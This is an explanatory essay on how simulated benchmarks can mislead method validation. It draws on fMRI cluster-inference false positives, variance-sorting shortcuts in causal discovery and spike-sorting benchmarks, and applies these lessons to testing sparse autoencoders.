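Scanning people is expensive, and for a long time researchers validated fMRI statistics mainly on simulated data, as Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson noted in *Can Parametric Statistical Methods Be Trusted for fMRI Based Group Studies?* (2015). The natural way to simulate smooth noise is to blur random numbers with a Gaussian filter, which builds the main assumption of random field theory into the test. In such simulations, random field theory usually kept the error rate at or below 5 per cent. For structural brain scans, cluster tests controlled false positives across a wide range of simulated conditions, but on real images the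 false-positive rate reached 67.6 per cent at the worst settings.

Large public collections of scans made a better test possible. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson took resting-state scans, which are recorded while people lie in the scanner without a task, and analysed them as if there had been one. They made up a timetable for each supposed task, such as alternating ten seconds of activity with ten seconds of rest, and used the software to look for brain responses that matched it. Nobody had performed the task, so any significant cluster was a false positive.

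They published the full results of 3 million such analyses in *Cluster failure* (2016). The scans came from 499 healthy people in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu. For each combination of settings, Eklund and his co-authors drew random groups of 20 or 40 people 1,000 times. Some analyses tested whether one group showed any activation, and others whether two groups differed. They also varied the pretend task, the amount of blurring and the cluster-forming threshold. If the software had worked as intended, about 50 of every 1,000 analyses would have reported a cluster.

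The actual number was often several times higher. With 20 people from Beijing split into two groups, 8 millimetres of blurring and a threshold of p = 0.01, the error rate was 13 to 20 per cent for SPM, 14 to 18 per cent for FSL's standard method and 23 to 31 per cent for AFNI. The highest rate in the study was 70 per cent, for FSL on lightly blurred scans from Oulu. Tests of single voxels stayed within the 5 per cent limit and were often well below it.

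For comparison, the researchers ran a permutation test on the same scans. To compare two groups, this test shuffles the group labels thousands of times and records the largest cluster after each shuffle. The cutoff is the size that only 5 per cent of these largest clusters exceed. The test needs no assumption about how voxels correlate, because shuffling the labels leaves the correlations in the scans unchanged. It had the correct error rate in all comparisons of two groups, but not in all tests of a single group.

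### Which assumption failed

The 2015 preprint measured the correlation between voxels up to 20 millimetres apart. The correlation was close to the Gaussian curve at short distances but much higher than the curve at longer ones. The single-voxel statistics, however, matched their theoretical distribution for most of the software. So roughly the right number of voxels passed the threshold by chance, but they clumped together more than the software's assumptions allowed for.

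Suppose that the 500 voxels in the earlier example form 10 clusters of 50 voxels on average, instead of 20 clusters of 25. If the software still uses its cutoff of 270 voxels, the formula gives an error rate of about 21 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that moderate extra clumping can quadruple the error rate.

This also explains why the threshold made such a difference. A threshold of p = 0.01 produces large clusters, whose size depends on correlations between distant voxels, where the Gaussian curve is wrong. The curve is a better approximation for the small clusters that a threshold of p = 0.001 produces.

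The assumption that the images are equally smooth across the brain also failed. False clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the back of the brain where the images are especially smooth. Hayasaka, Phan and colleagues had already warned in 2004, in *Nonstationary cluster-size inference with random field and permutation methods*, that uneven smoothness causes false positives in smooth regions and hides real activity in rough ones. *Cluster failure* still treats the shape of the correlation curve as the main cause.

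Eklund and his colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in the AFNI program that simulates noise clusters, and many news reports blamed the high error rates on it. The program treated the edges of the image wrongly and therefore set the cutoff too low. In one example, fixing the bug only reduced the error rate from 31.0 to 27.1 per cent with the lower threshold, and from 11.5 to 8.6 per cent with the higher one. The corrected program still gave the wrong cutoff because it simulated the wrong kind of noise.

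### How many studies were affected

The original paper said that the results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question. That was an estimate of the entire fMRI literature, and Nichols soon regretted using it. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he started with the 40,000 papers and multiplied by the share that contained data (0.80), the share of those that corrected for multiple tests (0.59), the share of those that used clusters (0.79) and the share of those with a threshold of 0.01 or laxer (0.24):

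$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600$$

He rounded this to about 3,500 papers. The journal first declined to print a correction but later did, and the sentence now refers to "a number of fMRI studies". Nichols stressed that these papers were not necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis. By the same calculation, about 13,000 papers with data had not corrected for multiple tests. Some relied on a rule of thumb that combined a threshold of p = 0.001 with a minimum cluster size of ten voxels. In the preprint, this rule produced at least one false cluster in 50 to 90 per cent of analyses with nearly all the software.

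In *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Brown and Behrmann thought that the overstatement had cast doubt on fMRI as a whole and possibly damaged the field. In a letter published with theirs, Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, objected to the emphasis on the 70 per cent figure. They put most of the error rates at 20 to 40 per cent for the lower threshold and 5 to 15 per cent for the higher one. Eklund and his co-authors agreed that quoting the maximum was too pessimistic. But a researcher who relied on a 5 per cent error rate would still be badly misled if the actual rate were 20 per cent.

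### The replies

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argue that the results support random field theory. Cluster tests failed only at low cluster-forming thresholds, and the theory's formulas are approximations that hold only at high ones. They therefore regard the failure as a well-known result of using the method outside its proper range. When they compared groups of Beijing subjects in SPM with a threshold of p = 0.001, the error rates were acceptable.

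This is good practical advice, and a letter from Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada supports it. They reanalysed real task data with a permutation method that limits the share of false clusters among those reported. Nearly all the clusters that were significant with the stricter threshold survived, but of those significant with the laxer threshold, only clusters with corrected p-values below 0.00001 survived reliably.

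But the low threshold doesn't fully explain the failures. AFNI failed too, even though it counts simulated clusters and so doesn't need the high-threshold formula. In earlier simulations with Gaussian noise, a low threshold had tended to make random field theory too cautious, which is the opposite error. When Cox and colleagues replaced the Gaussian curve in AFNI with one that has a longer tail, all the false-positive rates fell, although some stayed above 5 per cent. A high threshold seems to help mostly by limiting the errors that a wrong noise model causes.

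Flandin and Friston also used voxels of 3 millimetres, while Eklund and his colleagues had resampled the scans to SPM's default of 2 millimetres. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of voxel size on 47 resting-state scans. Resampling to smaller voxels adds no information, because the software only interpolates between measured values. Yet the corrected p-values fell as the grid became finer, on average to less than half. This supports Flandin and Friston's claim that the test can behave well with suitable settings, but it also means that a researcher could make a result significant by choosing a finer grid.

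Another objection was that rest is not a clean null, because people in a scanner think, daydream and notice sounds, and their brains show organised activity in the default mode network. Scott Slotnick argued that the supposed false positives were real activity of this kind. Flandin and Friston objected more narrowly that the original study gave every subject the same pretend timetable, so anything that happened at the same time in all the scans, such as a drift at the start, could look like a response to the task. They pointed out that even the permutation method sometimes reported too many clusters in tests of a single group.

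Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017) that daydreaming could cause a false group result only if it followed the pretend timetable in many people at once. This was unlikely, because four different timetables had given similar error rates. They had also found the same error rates when they randomly split people who performed a real task into two groups, which should not differ. The long-range correlations were still present in task scans after the task response was subtracted. Other researchers had also found these correlations in scans of phantoms, which are inanimate test objects, so at least part of the problem comes from the scanner.

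Nichols and colleagues also inspected the program that Slotnick used to defend the standard methods. It generates Gaussian noise and blurs it with a Gaussian filter, so it makes the disputed assumption. Slotnick had tested it on real data from one task and found no false positives, but Nichols and colleagues considered a single dataset too little evidence.

### The answer of 2018

In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tested the criticism of the pretend tasks. They created two new designs, each with two pretend tasks and longer rests, and looked for differences between the tasks. In one design, every subject had a different random timetable, so no event could coincide with the same moment of the task in all subjects. The error rates did not improve, and with the randomised timetable they were slightly worse if anything, so a shared timetable was not the cause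 of the inflated rates.

However, the critics were partly right about tests of a single group. Maps of the false clusters from Oulu showed a pattern around a large vein at the top of the brain, where the signal fluctuated strongly and sometimes matched a pretend task by chance. Such an artefact cancels out when researchers compare two groups but not when they test one. The Oulu voxels also had two to three times the volume of those from the other sites, which makes such noise more prominent.

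Eklund and colleagues then used a program that recognises and removes artefacts from the scans. With this cleaning and a two-sided test, the permutation method had the correct error rate at all three sites, although they had to retrain the program on Oulu's own scans. The same cleaning did not bring the error rate of FSL's standard cluster test to 5 per cent. Artefacts therefore make real scans an imperfect null, but they do not explain why the standard test failed. The 2018 paper also revised the number of studies with the most problematic setting to about 2,500 out of 23,000.

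Resting scans with a pretend task have since become a routine check. *Anatomically constrained volumetric smoothing enhances fMRI reliability while avoiding smoothing artifacts*, for example, uses them to count the false-positive voxels from a new blurring method, which probably violates the Gaussian assumption.

### Sorting by variance in causal discovery

Causal discovery has a similar problem, but researchers there had not stated the crucial assumption. Its methods use a table of observations to estimate a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The true graph is rarely available for real data, so researchers usually test the methods on simulated data. They create a random graph, give each arrow a random strength, generate data from the graph and check whether a method can recover the graph from the data.

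Suppose that $X$ has a variance of 1, and that $Y$ is equal to $X$ plus independent noise that also has a variance of 1. $Y$ then has a variance of 2. Anyone who sorts the two variables by variance will put the cause first, without looking at how they are related. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this works surprisingly well on common benchmarks. ("DAG" stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows never lead back to where they started.)

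A method that minimises squared error will exploit the same pattern even if its designers never intended it to. If $X$ causes $Y$, the model has to account for all the variance of $X$ and for the part of $Y$ that $X$ can't predict. In the reverse model, $Y$ comes first, and half of the variance of $X$ remains unexplained. The total errors are

$$X \to Y:\; 1 + 1 = 2, \qquad\qquad Y \to X:\; 2 + 0.5 = 2.5$$

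The method correctly chooses $X \to Y$. Suppose somebody records $X$ in units that make every value ten times as large. Its variance becomes 100, and the errors become 101 for the true direction and 52 for the false one. The method now chooses $Y \to X$, although the causal relationship has not changed. If both variables are rescaled to a variance of 1, the error is 1.5 in either direction. With Gaussian noise, the rescaled data contain no other clue to the direction.

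In larger graphs the pattern tends to get stronger, because each variable inherits variance from all its ancestors and adds some of its own. Reisach and colleagues measure the pattern's strength with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is chance level. With arrow strengths and noise levels like those in earlier benchmarks, average varsortability was above 0.94.

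To find out how much this helped, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude method. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each from the ones before it and keeps the arrows that improve the prediction enough. On the simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods with far more sophisticated optimisation. The researchers then rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, so the crude method could only order the variables at random. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise levels had performed excellently before rescaling, but did far worse after it. Another version of GOLEM, which allows unequal noise levels, did better after rescaling. The researchers had predicted this, because large differences in variance push its first optimisation steps in the wrong direction. But it still did not recover the true graph, or even the set of graphs that fit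 the data as well as the true one.

Sorting by variance also worked when the relationships between variables were not linear. In one such test, Reisach and colleagues drew an arrow from each variable to every variable with higher variance. On one type of dense graph, this method averaged 7.6 on a measure of wrong predictions about interventions, compared with 59.5 for a random order.

Real data may not have this pattern. In a well-known set of protein measurements from human cells, varsortability was 0.57, and the methods no longer showed the consistent ranking they had on simulated data. One dataset doesn't show how common the pattern is elsewhere, but this result makes the benchmark scores weak evidence that a method will work on similar measurements.

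Rescaling every variable seems an obvious repair, but it leaves another clue. Take a chain of four variables in which each is equal to the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1. Their variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. After rescaling, the correlations between neighbours are

$$\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71, \qquad \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82, \qquad \sqrt{3/4} \approx 0.87$$

Correlations between neighboring variables in a chain increase in the causal direction, because later variables inherit a larger share of their variation from earlier ones. Reisach and colleagues found that guessing a chain's direction from this increase beats chance even on rescaled data. Rescaling easily removed the first shortcut once somebody had noticed it, but it left this one in the benchmark.

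### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

SAEs and the generators used to test them share the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. A pass shows that an SAE's training works when this assumption is true. But it is not evidence that the assumption is true of a language model's activations, just as a correct error rate on blurred Gaussian noise was not evidence that brain scans contain such noise.

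A generator can also make the task easy by accident, as in causal discovery. Suppose it has 20 features, each active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. About 91 per cent of the inputs with any active feature then have exactly one. Each of those activation vectors points along a planted direction, so a program that lists the most common directions will find all 20 without any training. If an SAE also found them, that would not show that it can separate features that occur together. A language model presumably represents many things at once at each word, so the shortcut would seldom work there.

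A tester can look for such shortcuts by adding a crude method to the comparison, as Reisach and colleagues did. If listing common directions does as well as an SAE, the test is too easy to show anything about the SAE. The tester can also vary settings that should not decide the result, such as how often features occur together or how much their strengths differ. Neither check will reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but both take little effort.

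The comparison with fMRI has an important weakness, which is that SAEs are harder to check against real data. Cluster inference has a stated error rate, and researchers could test it on scans of resting brains, where the correct number of responses to a pretend task is zero. They could also measure the correlation between voxels directly and see that it was not Gaussian. SAEs have no stated error rate, and researchers have no equally direct way to measure whether a language model's features add up as an SAE requires.

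The comparison with causal discovery also has limits. Units of measurement are often arbitrary, so a method shouldn't draw causal conclusions from whether somebody recorded a distance in metres or yards. But the relative sizes of a network's activations come from the network itself and affect its later computations, so an SAE that uses them may be using real information. Reisach and colleagues similarly say that causal discovery methods should use variance if it carries information about the causal order.

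The linear assumption also has some support from real language models. Linear probes and differences between average activations work well on many concepts, so directions evidently capture part of what these models represent. But the Gaussian curve also described nearby voxels well enough for small clusters, and it still gave misleading results for large ones. Similarly, directions might be adequate for detecting a single topic but misleading about a feature such as the days of the week.

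## Does a failure count against the method or the simulation? Evidence from spike sorting

When a method fails a simulated test, its developers can reply that the simulation was unrealistic. They may be right, but the same reply could excuse any failure, so it needs its own evidence. Spike sorting provides a well-documented case. *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* (Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2020) reports that the widely used program Kilosort2 found 245 of the 250 neurons in a simulated recording, but also reported 147 that did not exist. Kilosort's developers later replied that the simulated spikes did not look like those of real neurons. If so, the simulation was in one respect harder than a real brain, but the argument for using planted tests as a minimum standard assumes that they are easier.

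### How a sorter turns voltages into neurons

An electrode in the brain measures the voltage around it about 30,000 times a second. When a nearby neuron fires, it produces a spike, a voltage swing that lasts a millisecond or two. The electrodes on modern probes are about 20 micrometres apart, so several pick up the same spike, and those closest to the neuron pick it up most strongly. The spike's waveform is its pattern over time and across electrodes. A neuron's average waveform is its template, and neurons in different positions usually have different templates.

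Most sorters filter the recording, detect candidate spikes and group those with similar waveforms. Many then search the recording again for each group's typical waveform, called its template. Kilosort also subtracts each match from the recording and looks for further spikes that overlapped with it. Each final group of spikes is called a unit. Ideally, a unit contains all the spikes of one neuron and no others, but a sorter can also split a neuron into two units, merge two neurons into one unit, or build a unit out of noise.

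Two facts about recordings affect nearly every test. First, the probe and the tissue move relative to each other. This movement, called drift, changes the waveforms over time. Second, a neuron cannot fire again during its refractory period, the 1 to 5 milliseconds after a spike. If a unit contains many pairs of spikes closer together than that, some of its spikes must come from elsewhere. This lets researchers detect some errors without an answer key.

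With an answer key, they pair each true neuron with the unit that best matches its spike times. The usual score for the pair is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP}$$

where $TP$ is the number of spikes that appear in both, $FN$ the number that the sorter missed, and $FP$ the number of extra spikes in the unit. If a neuron fires 100 times, and its unit contains 90 of those spikes and 10 others, the accuracy is 90/110, or about 0.82. Many studies count a neuron as found if the accuracy is at least 0.8.

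### Where the true spikes come from

The most direct answer key is a paired recording, in which a second electrode records the spikes of one neuron near the probe. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (Magland, Jun and colleagues, 2020) describes a public benchmark that includes 174 paired recordings. One set covers 15 neurons, but only 11 had a signal strong enough for any sorter to find. If a sorter wrongly splits or merges one of these 11, its average accuracy can change by 0.05, which is enough to decide which sorter ranks first.

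Paired recordings also tend to be easier to sort than those from ordinary experiments. In *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) object that the existing ones are very short and come from anaesthetised animals, whereas long recordings from awake animals have more drift and more neural activity. In fact, SpikeForest includes 29 from awake mice, but even its longest paired recording lasts only 36 minutes. The cells researchers manage to reach with a second electrode are also probably not a random sample.

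The planted spikes in a hybrid recording are usually copied from the templates of well-isolated neurons. Testers can only copy the template of a neuron that has already been found, so neurons that current sorters overlook never enter the answer key. If the recording drifts, the testers also have to estimate the drift and move the planted spikes to match. A sorter that relies on the same estimate would have an unfair advantage.

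In a biophysical simulation, a detailed computer model of a neuron computes the electric field around each spike. The tester can create as many neurons as needed, which is why the great majority of SpikeForest's roughly 35,000 true units come from simulations of various kinds. Simplifications in the cell models and the artificial noise introduce bias, and it is hard to know in advance which of them will affect a sorter. Some testers compromise by adding waveforms from real recordings to artificial noise.

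### Rankings that change with the source

Magland and colleagues ran ten sorters on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories. No sorter was the most accurate on all of them. IronClust, Kilosort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS were each among the best in at least six sets of recordings, but not always the same sets. IronClust was especially strong on simulated and drifting recordings, and MountainSort4 on recordings from only one or four electrodes.

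The source of the recordings could affect the choice between two versions of the same program. Kilosort2 had a higher average accuracy than the original Kilosort, especially on paired recordings, but on simulated recordings the original found more neurons with an accuracy above 0.8, particularly with four electrodes. Part of this contrast may arise because the two results use different measures. SpyKING CIRCUS, for instance, was among the best in ten sets by average accuracy but ranked much lower by the number of neurons above 0.8.

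The sets also differ in species, brain region and number of electrodes, so the rankings may have changed for reasons other than the source of the ground truth. Tridesclous did well on two sets of simulations and on paired recordings from the mouse retina but much worse on most of the others, which a simple division into real and simulated data would not have predicted.

The kinds of error give clearer evidence against the simulations. On paired recordings, most sorters had much lower precision than recall, so wrong spikes in their units were a bigger problem than missing ones. On simulated recordings, precision was often higher than recall. Magland and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulations may not yet reproduce the firing patterns and noise of real recordings. A simulation like this could mislead developers more than one that is just too easy, because they would try to catch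 more spikes when on real data they mainly needed to keep wrong ones out.

SpikeForest did not score units that matched no true neuron. Paired recordings cannot reveal such units, because the probe picks up many neurons besides the one that the second electrode records. Magland and colleagues mention that Kilosort2 produced the most such units on simulated recordings, but give no figures.

### Six sorters, one recording

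Buccino and colleagues supplied the figures later that year. They first ran six sorters on 15 minutes of a real recording from a mouse that was running on a disk and watching visual stimuli. The recording came from a Neuropixels probe, a common type with 384 channels. They then ran the same sorters, with the same settings, on a simulated ten-minute recording.

| Sorter | Units, real recording | Units, simulation of 250 neurons |
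|---|---|---|
| SpyKING CIRCUS | 628 | 343 |
| Kilosort2 | 446 | 415 |
| HDSort | 317 | 458 |
| IronClust | 233 | 283 |
| HerdingSpikes2 | 210 | 233 |
| Tridesclous | 187 | 189 |

Buccino and colleagues give the total for the real recording as 2,031, although the six counts add up to 2,021. They treated two units as the same if half of their spikes matched. Even by this lenient rule, all six sorters agreed on just 33 units. The sorters disagreed to a similar extent on two other recordings, one of them from a retina.

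However, the total counts a neuron once for every sorter that found it, so "33 out of 2,031" overstates the disagreement. *RT-Sort* (Van der Molen, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,356 distinct units. Of these, 1,093 appeared in only one sorter's output, which is still about four out of five.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which sorter is wrong. A unit that only one sorter reports may be noise, or it may be a faint neuron that the other five missed. Buccino and colleagues meant the simulation to answer this question. They produced it with MEArec, a program that uses biophysically detailed cell models. The simulated neurons fired independently, and the added noise was Gaussian.

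Kilosort2 reported 415 units, of which 245 matched a neuron well, 147 matched none, 21 duplicated a neuron it had already found, and 2 merged several neurons. It found more of the neurons than any other sorter. HDSort reported even more false units, while Tridesclous reported very few.

Nearly every false unit was found by only one sorter, whereas most of the real neurons were found by several. Buccino and colleagues therefore suggest using agreement between sorters to remove false units. With fewer than four sorters, however, this can also discard many real neurons that only one sorter found.

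The simulation did not reproduce the disagreement on the real recording. All six sorters agreed on 139 neurons in the simulation and 33 in the real recording, even though they reported slightly fewer units in total on the simulation. This suggests that the real recording was harder in some way that the simulation left out.

Two experts also went through Kilosort2's 446 units from the real recording by hand. Both experts rejected the same 174 units, or 39 per cent. In the simulation, false and duplicate units made up 40 per cent of Kilosort2's output. The similarity may be a coincidence, since an expert can also reject a unit because it mixes the spikes of several real neurons. The experts also disagreed about more than a third of the remaining units.

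### Were the simulated spikes to blame?

Pachitariu and colleagues, who develop Kilosort, attribute the false units to the simulated waveforms. They measured how long each waveform took to rise from its trough to the following peak, and how far it spread along the probe. By these measures, the simulated neurons fell outside the range of real ones. They then halved the duration of every simulated spike by keeping only every second sample of the recording, and ran Kilosort2 again. They conclude that the mismatched waveforms explain why the 2020 study found so many false units.

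This is a much better reply than calling the simulation unrealistic, because Pachitariu and colleagues named a property that differed from real data, changed it and looked at the effect on the errors. Developers of interpretability methods could do the same. Suppose a circuit search fails on a network with a planted circuit, and the search's developers blame the network's unusually small gradients. They should show that the search succeeds on a network with larger gradients that is otherwise as similar as possible.

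Researchers outside the Kilosort team also noticed the odd waveforms. Van der Molen and colleagues tested their own sorter, RT-Sort, on the same 250 simulated neurons, and it detected only 120 units. Almost all the spikes it assigned to those units were correct, but it missed many others. In a test on four real neurons in a dish, where a second electrode confirmed the spikes, it had found 91 per cent of them. The researchers suspect that unrealistic waveforms were partly responsible for the misses. The same simulation may therefore have caused one sorter to report false neurons and another to miss true spikes.

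Both groups were explaining the weaknesses of their own software, so they had an interest in blaming the simulation. The other side had an interest too, because Alessio Buccino, the first author of the 2020 study, also co-wrote MEArec.

The waveforms are probably not the whole explanation. The two experts examined a real recording, where the spikes had their natural shapes, and still rejected more than a third of Kilosort2's units. Some of those units may have been mixtures of real neurons, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

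Pachitariu and colleagues also built new tests with waveforms from real recordings. For the hybrid test, they ran Kilosort4 on three recordings with little drift and chose 100 well-isolated units from each. They copied the average waveforms of these units to other positions on the probe and planted them at random times. The "true" neurons therefore had the waveforms of units that Kilosort4 had already found. Every version of Kilosort except the first did better than every rival sorter, and Kilosort4 did best.

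To simulate drift, the researchers needed to know how a neuron's waveform changes as the probe moves. They learned this from 11 real recordings with large drift, using spikes that pyKilosort, another version of the program, had identified. They discarded about a quarter of the units because their waveforms had changed in ways that drift was unlikely to explain. Each simulated recording contained 600 neurons for the sorters to find and 600 fainter sources as background.

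Pachitariu and colleagues counted a neuron as found if the shares of wrong and missed spikes added up to less than 20 per cent. Kilosort4 found 80 to 90 per cent of the neurons in these simulations, while IronClust, the next best sorter, generally found about half. Kilosort4 produced about as many false units as the other sorters, generally between 50 and 100. Pachitariu and colleagues think these were mostly pieces of true neurons that had failed to reach the required score.

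The team that built the winning sorter also built the tests and drew the answer keys from its own software. If some real neurons have irregular waveforms that no version of Kilosort can isolate, they cannot appear in the answer key, so the tests don't penalize Kilosort for missing them or credit a rival for finding them. The team also discarded the most changeable waveforms, which may have had a similar effect.

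The ranking may still be right. All the sorters had to find the same planted spikes, Pachitariu and colleagues searched for good detection thresholds for the strongest competing sorters, and Kilosort4's lead was large. A fairer test would use planted neurons from several sorters, or at least check whether the lead shrinks when the neurons come from a competing sorter.

### What a hybrid recording cannot count

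Suppose a tester plants 50 neurons in a real recording. A sorter reports 400 units, and 45 of them match planted neurons, so it has recovered 90 per cent of the planted neurons. The other 355 units may be real neurons already in the recording, or they may be noise. Nobody has labelled them, so the share of genuine neurons among the 400 units could be anything from 11 to 100 per cent.

A second sorter might also recover 45 planted neurons but report only 150 units, and it would get the same recovery score. It may have avoided 250 false discoveries or missed 250 real neurons. The hybrid test can't show which, although the difference matters to anyone using the output.

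A hybrid test can reveal wrong spikes within the 45 matched units. The tester knows when each planted neuron fired, so any other spike in its unit is an error, whatever caused it. Studies with hybrid data can therefore report precision. This is the share of spikes in matched units that are correct, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of units that are real.

Researchers use proxy metrics to judge the remaining units. In the 2020 simulation, Buccino and colleagues tested one of these metrics by removing the Kilosort2 units whose refractory periods suggested that more than 20 per cent of their spikes came from elsewhere. This reduced the number of false units from 147 to 93 and the number of well-detected neurons only from 245 to 241. The check was worthwhile, but nearly two thirds of the false units passed it. Signal strength was not a good guide either, because many of Kilosort2's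 false units appeared to have strong signals.

The best proxy can also depend on the sorter. In one set of simulated recordings from four electrodes, Magland and colleagues compared three measures with the true accuracy of each unit. Signal strength and refractory periods predicted accuracy for IronClust, but only the firing rate did for Kilosort2. A proxy is also less informative if the sorter itself uses it. Kilosort4 checks refractory periods when it decides whether to merge two groups of spikes, so clean refractory periods in its output result partly from that check.

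A hybrid test of an SAE would have the same gap. A tester could add a known direction to a language model's activations and check whether a latent matches it, but the test would not show how many of the dictionary's other latents, possibly thousands, correspond to something the model represents. The tester would also have no equivalent of the refractory period to check against, because no comparable law limits when a feature can be active. A fully synthetic test can count false discoveries, but its data may not be realistic.

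### Spikes that collide

A sorter can score well on every neuron and still give a false picture of how neurons fire together. In a collision, two neighbouring neurons fire at almost the same moment, and their waveforms add up to a shape that may match neither template. Garcia, Buccino and Yger (2022) studied collisions in *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?*, using simulated recordings of 20 neurons each. They made five recordings for each combination of three firing rates and three levels of correlation between the neurons.

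With independent neurons that fired five times a second, most of the sorters had an average accuracy of about 0.95. Garcia and colleagues then looked only at spikes that two neurons fired within 2 milliseconds of each other. The sorters missed a much larger share of these, especially when the neurons had similar templates. Kilosort 1 and 2 did best. HerdingSpikes and IronClust, which do not try to separate overlapping spikes, did worse.

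Neuroscientists measure synchrony with a cross-correlogram, a chart of how often one neuron fires at each delay before or after another. For some sorters, including HDSort, HerdingSpikes and IronClust, the error in this chart exceeded 50 per cent at short delays.

It may seem odd that accuracy can be so high when the error in synchrony is so large. Suppose that two neurons fire independently, five times a second each, for 30 minutes. Each produces about 9,000 spikes. The expected number of pairs that fall within 0.4 milliseconds of each other by chance is

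$$5 \times 5 \times 0.0008 \times 1800 = 36$$

Suppose the sorter misses one of the two spikes in half of these pairs and makes no other errors. It has missed 18 of 18,000 spikes, so its recall is 99.9 per cent. But the number of near-simultaneous pairs it detects has fallen from 36 to 18. A neuroscientist would see a dip in the chart and might conclude that the neurons avoid firing together, although they fire independently.

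Paired recordings can't expose this error, because the researcher knows the true spikes of only one of the two neurons. Garcia and colleagues know of no real recording that comes with the true spikes of a whole population, so they had to use simulations. They made them with MEArec, the program behind the disputed recording of 2020. Kilosort2 again reported many false units, which outnumbered the well-detected ones. Because both results depend on MEArec, the new one doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

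The findings about collisions are probably more robust. Overlapping waveforms add up whatever their exact shapes, and for most sorters the share of missed collisions hardly changed with the firing rate or the level of correlation. But how often collisions cause sorting errors in practice depends on how similar the templates of neighbouring neurons are, which may vary between brain regions.

Recovery scores for SAEs can hide the same kind of error. If two planted features rarely occur together, an SAE may represent each well when it occurs alone but fail on most inputs that contain both. The average score would barely change. Someone studying how a model combines two concepts cares about exactly those inputs, so a tester should score them separately.

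### New benchmarks and their reviewers

In 2026, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics published *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, which includes a hybrid benchmark large enough to check some of the claims about Kilosort4. They planted only ten neurons at a time in each of 96 real recordings, because more could change the character of the recording. They did this five times per recording with different random choices, which gave 4,800 planted neurons.

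Kilosort4 did better than the older Kilosort2.5, especially on neurons with weak signals. At a very lenient accuracy threshold of 0.2, it matched 3,652 of the planted neurons (76 per cent), while Kilosort2.5 matched 3,046 (63 per cent). When both sorters found the same neuron, Kilosort4 tended to capture more of its spikes but also to include slightly more spikes that did not belong to it.

The two versions rank in the same order as in the developers' own tests, but their level of performance differs. Pachitariu and colleagues had reported that Kilosort4 found 80 to 90 per cent of neurons by a much stricter criterion. The two tests used different recordings and spike strengths, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the gap is a good reason not to use a recovery rate from one benchmark to predict performance on a new recording.

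The Allen Institute's comparison also doesn't settle the dispute about circularity. It covers two versions of Kilosort and no competing spike sorters. Some of the planted templates came from the International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration. The laboratory used pyKilosort to process the recordings in Pachitariu and colleagues' drift study, and may well have used a version of Kilosort to obtain these templates too.

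The same benchmark allows a rare comparison between a simulated and a hybrid test of the same question. Laboratories could save a lot of storage by compressing recordings with some loss of detail, and Buccino and others had found in earlier tests on simulated data that this did not harm spike sorting. The hybrid test confirmed this for the Neuropixels 1.0 probe but showed a slight loss of accuracy for the newer Neuropixels 2.0, mainly for neurons with weak signals, which are the hardest to sort. The simulated tests were nearly right but missed this loss.

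The journal eLife called the evidence for the pipeline compelling, and the reviewers had no serious objections to the revised version. One reviewer had originally asked how far such benchmark results would generalise to real data. In the final paper, Buccino and colleagues acknowledge that their planted neurons fire at random instead of following the activity around them. They also spread the neurons evenly along the probe and did not match the templates to the brain region. They say nobody has yet tested whether more realistic planting would change the sorters' accuracy.

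Reviewers were much more critical of *Opening the black box*, another eLife paper. It divides sorters into steps, tests each step on simulated data and combines the best ones into a new sorter called Lupin, which outperformed Kilosort4 in these simulations. One reviewer pointed out that nearly all the evidence came from a single, deliberately simplified simulation. The reviewer also warned of overfitting, since choosing every step for its performance on one benchmark will tend to produce a sorter that does well on that benchmark. In its assessment, eLife called the evidence incomplete and the test data insufficiently diverse.

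Another reviewer objected that the simulator builds each waveform from a simple mathematical curve and adds Gaussian noise, and wanted it to use biophysical equations, noise from real recordings, or both. But biophysical equations had produced the waveforms that Pachitariu and colleagues found unrealistic, so a more detailed model isn't necessarily closer to real data in the ways that affect spike sorting.

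A third reviewer thought that simulated data could provide useful benchmarks without matching experiments perfectly, as long as users check how well the data resemble their own recordings. The reviewer who had warned of overfitting recommended several kinds of simulation, different probes and additional checks on real recordings. Such a range of tests would also make failures easier to interpret. If a sorter reports many false units in all of them, the waveforms of one simulator are unlikely to be the cause.

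## Does a fully known system supply one correct answer? Evidence from built circuits and a microprocessor

A spike either came from a particular neuron or it didn't, so a tester who knows the true spikes can easily write an answer key for a spike sorter. An explanation of how a system computes is harder to grade, because even someone who knows every part of the system can describe it correctly in several ways, and a method may find a correct description that is not in the answer key.

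### A chip with every transistor visible

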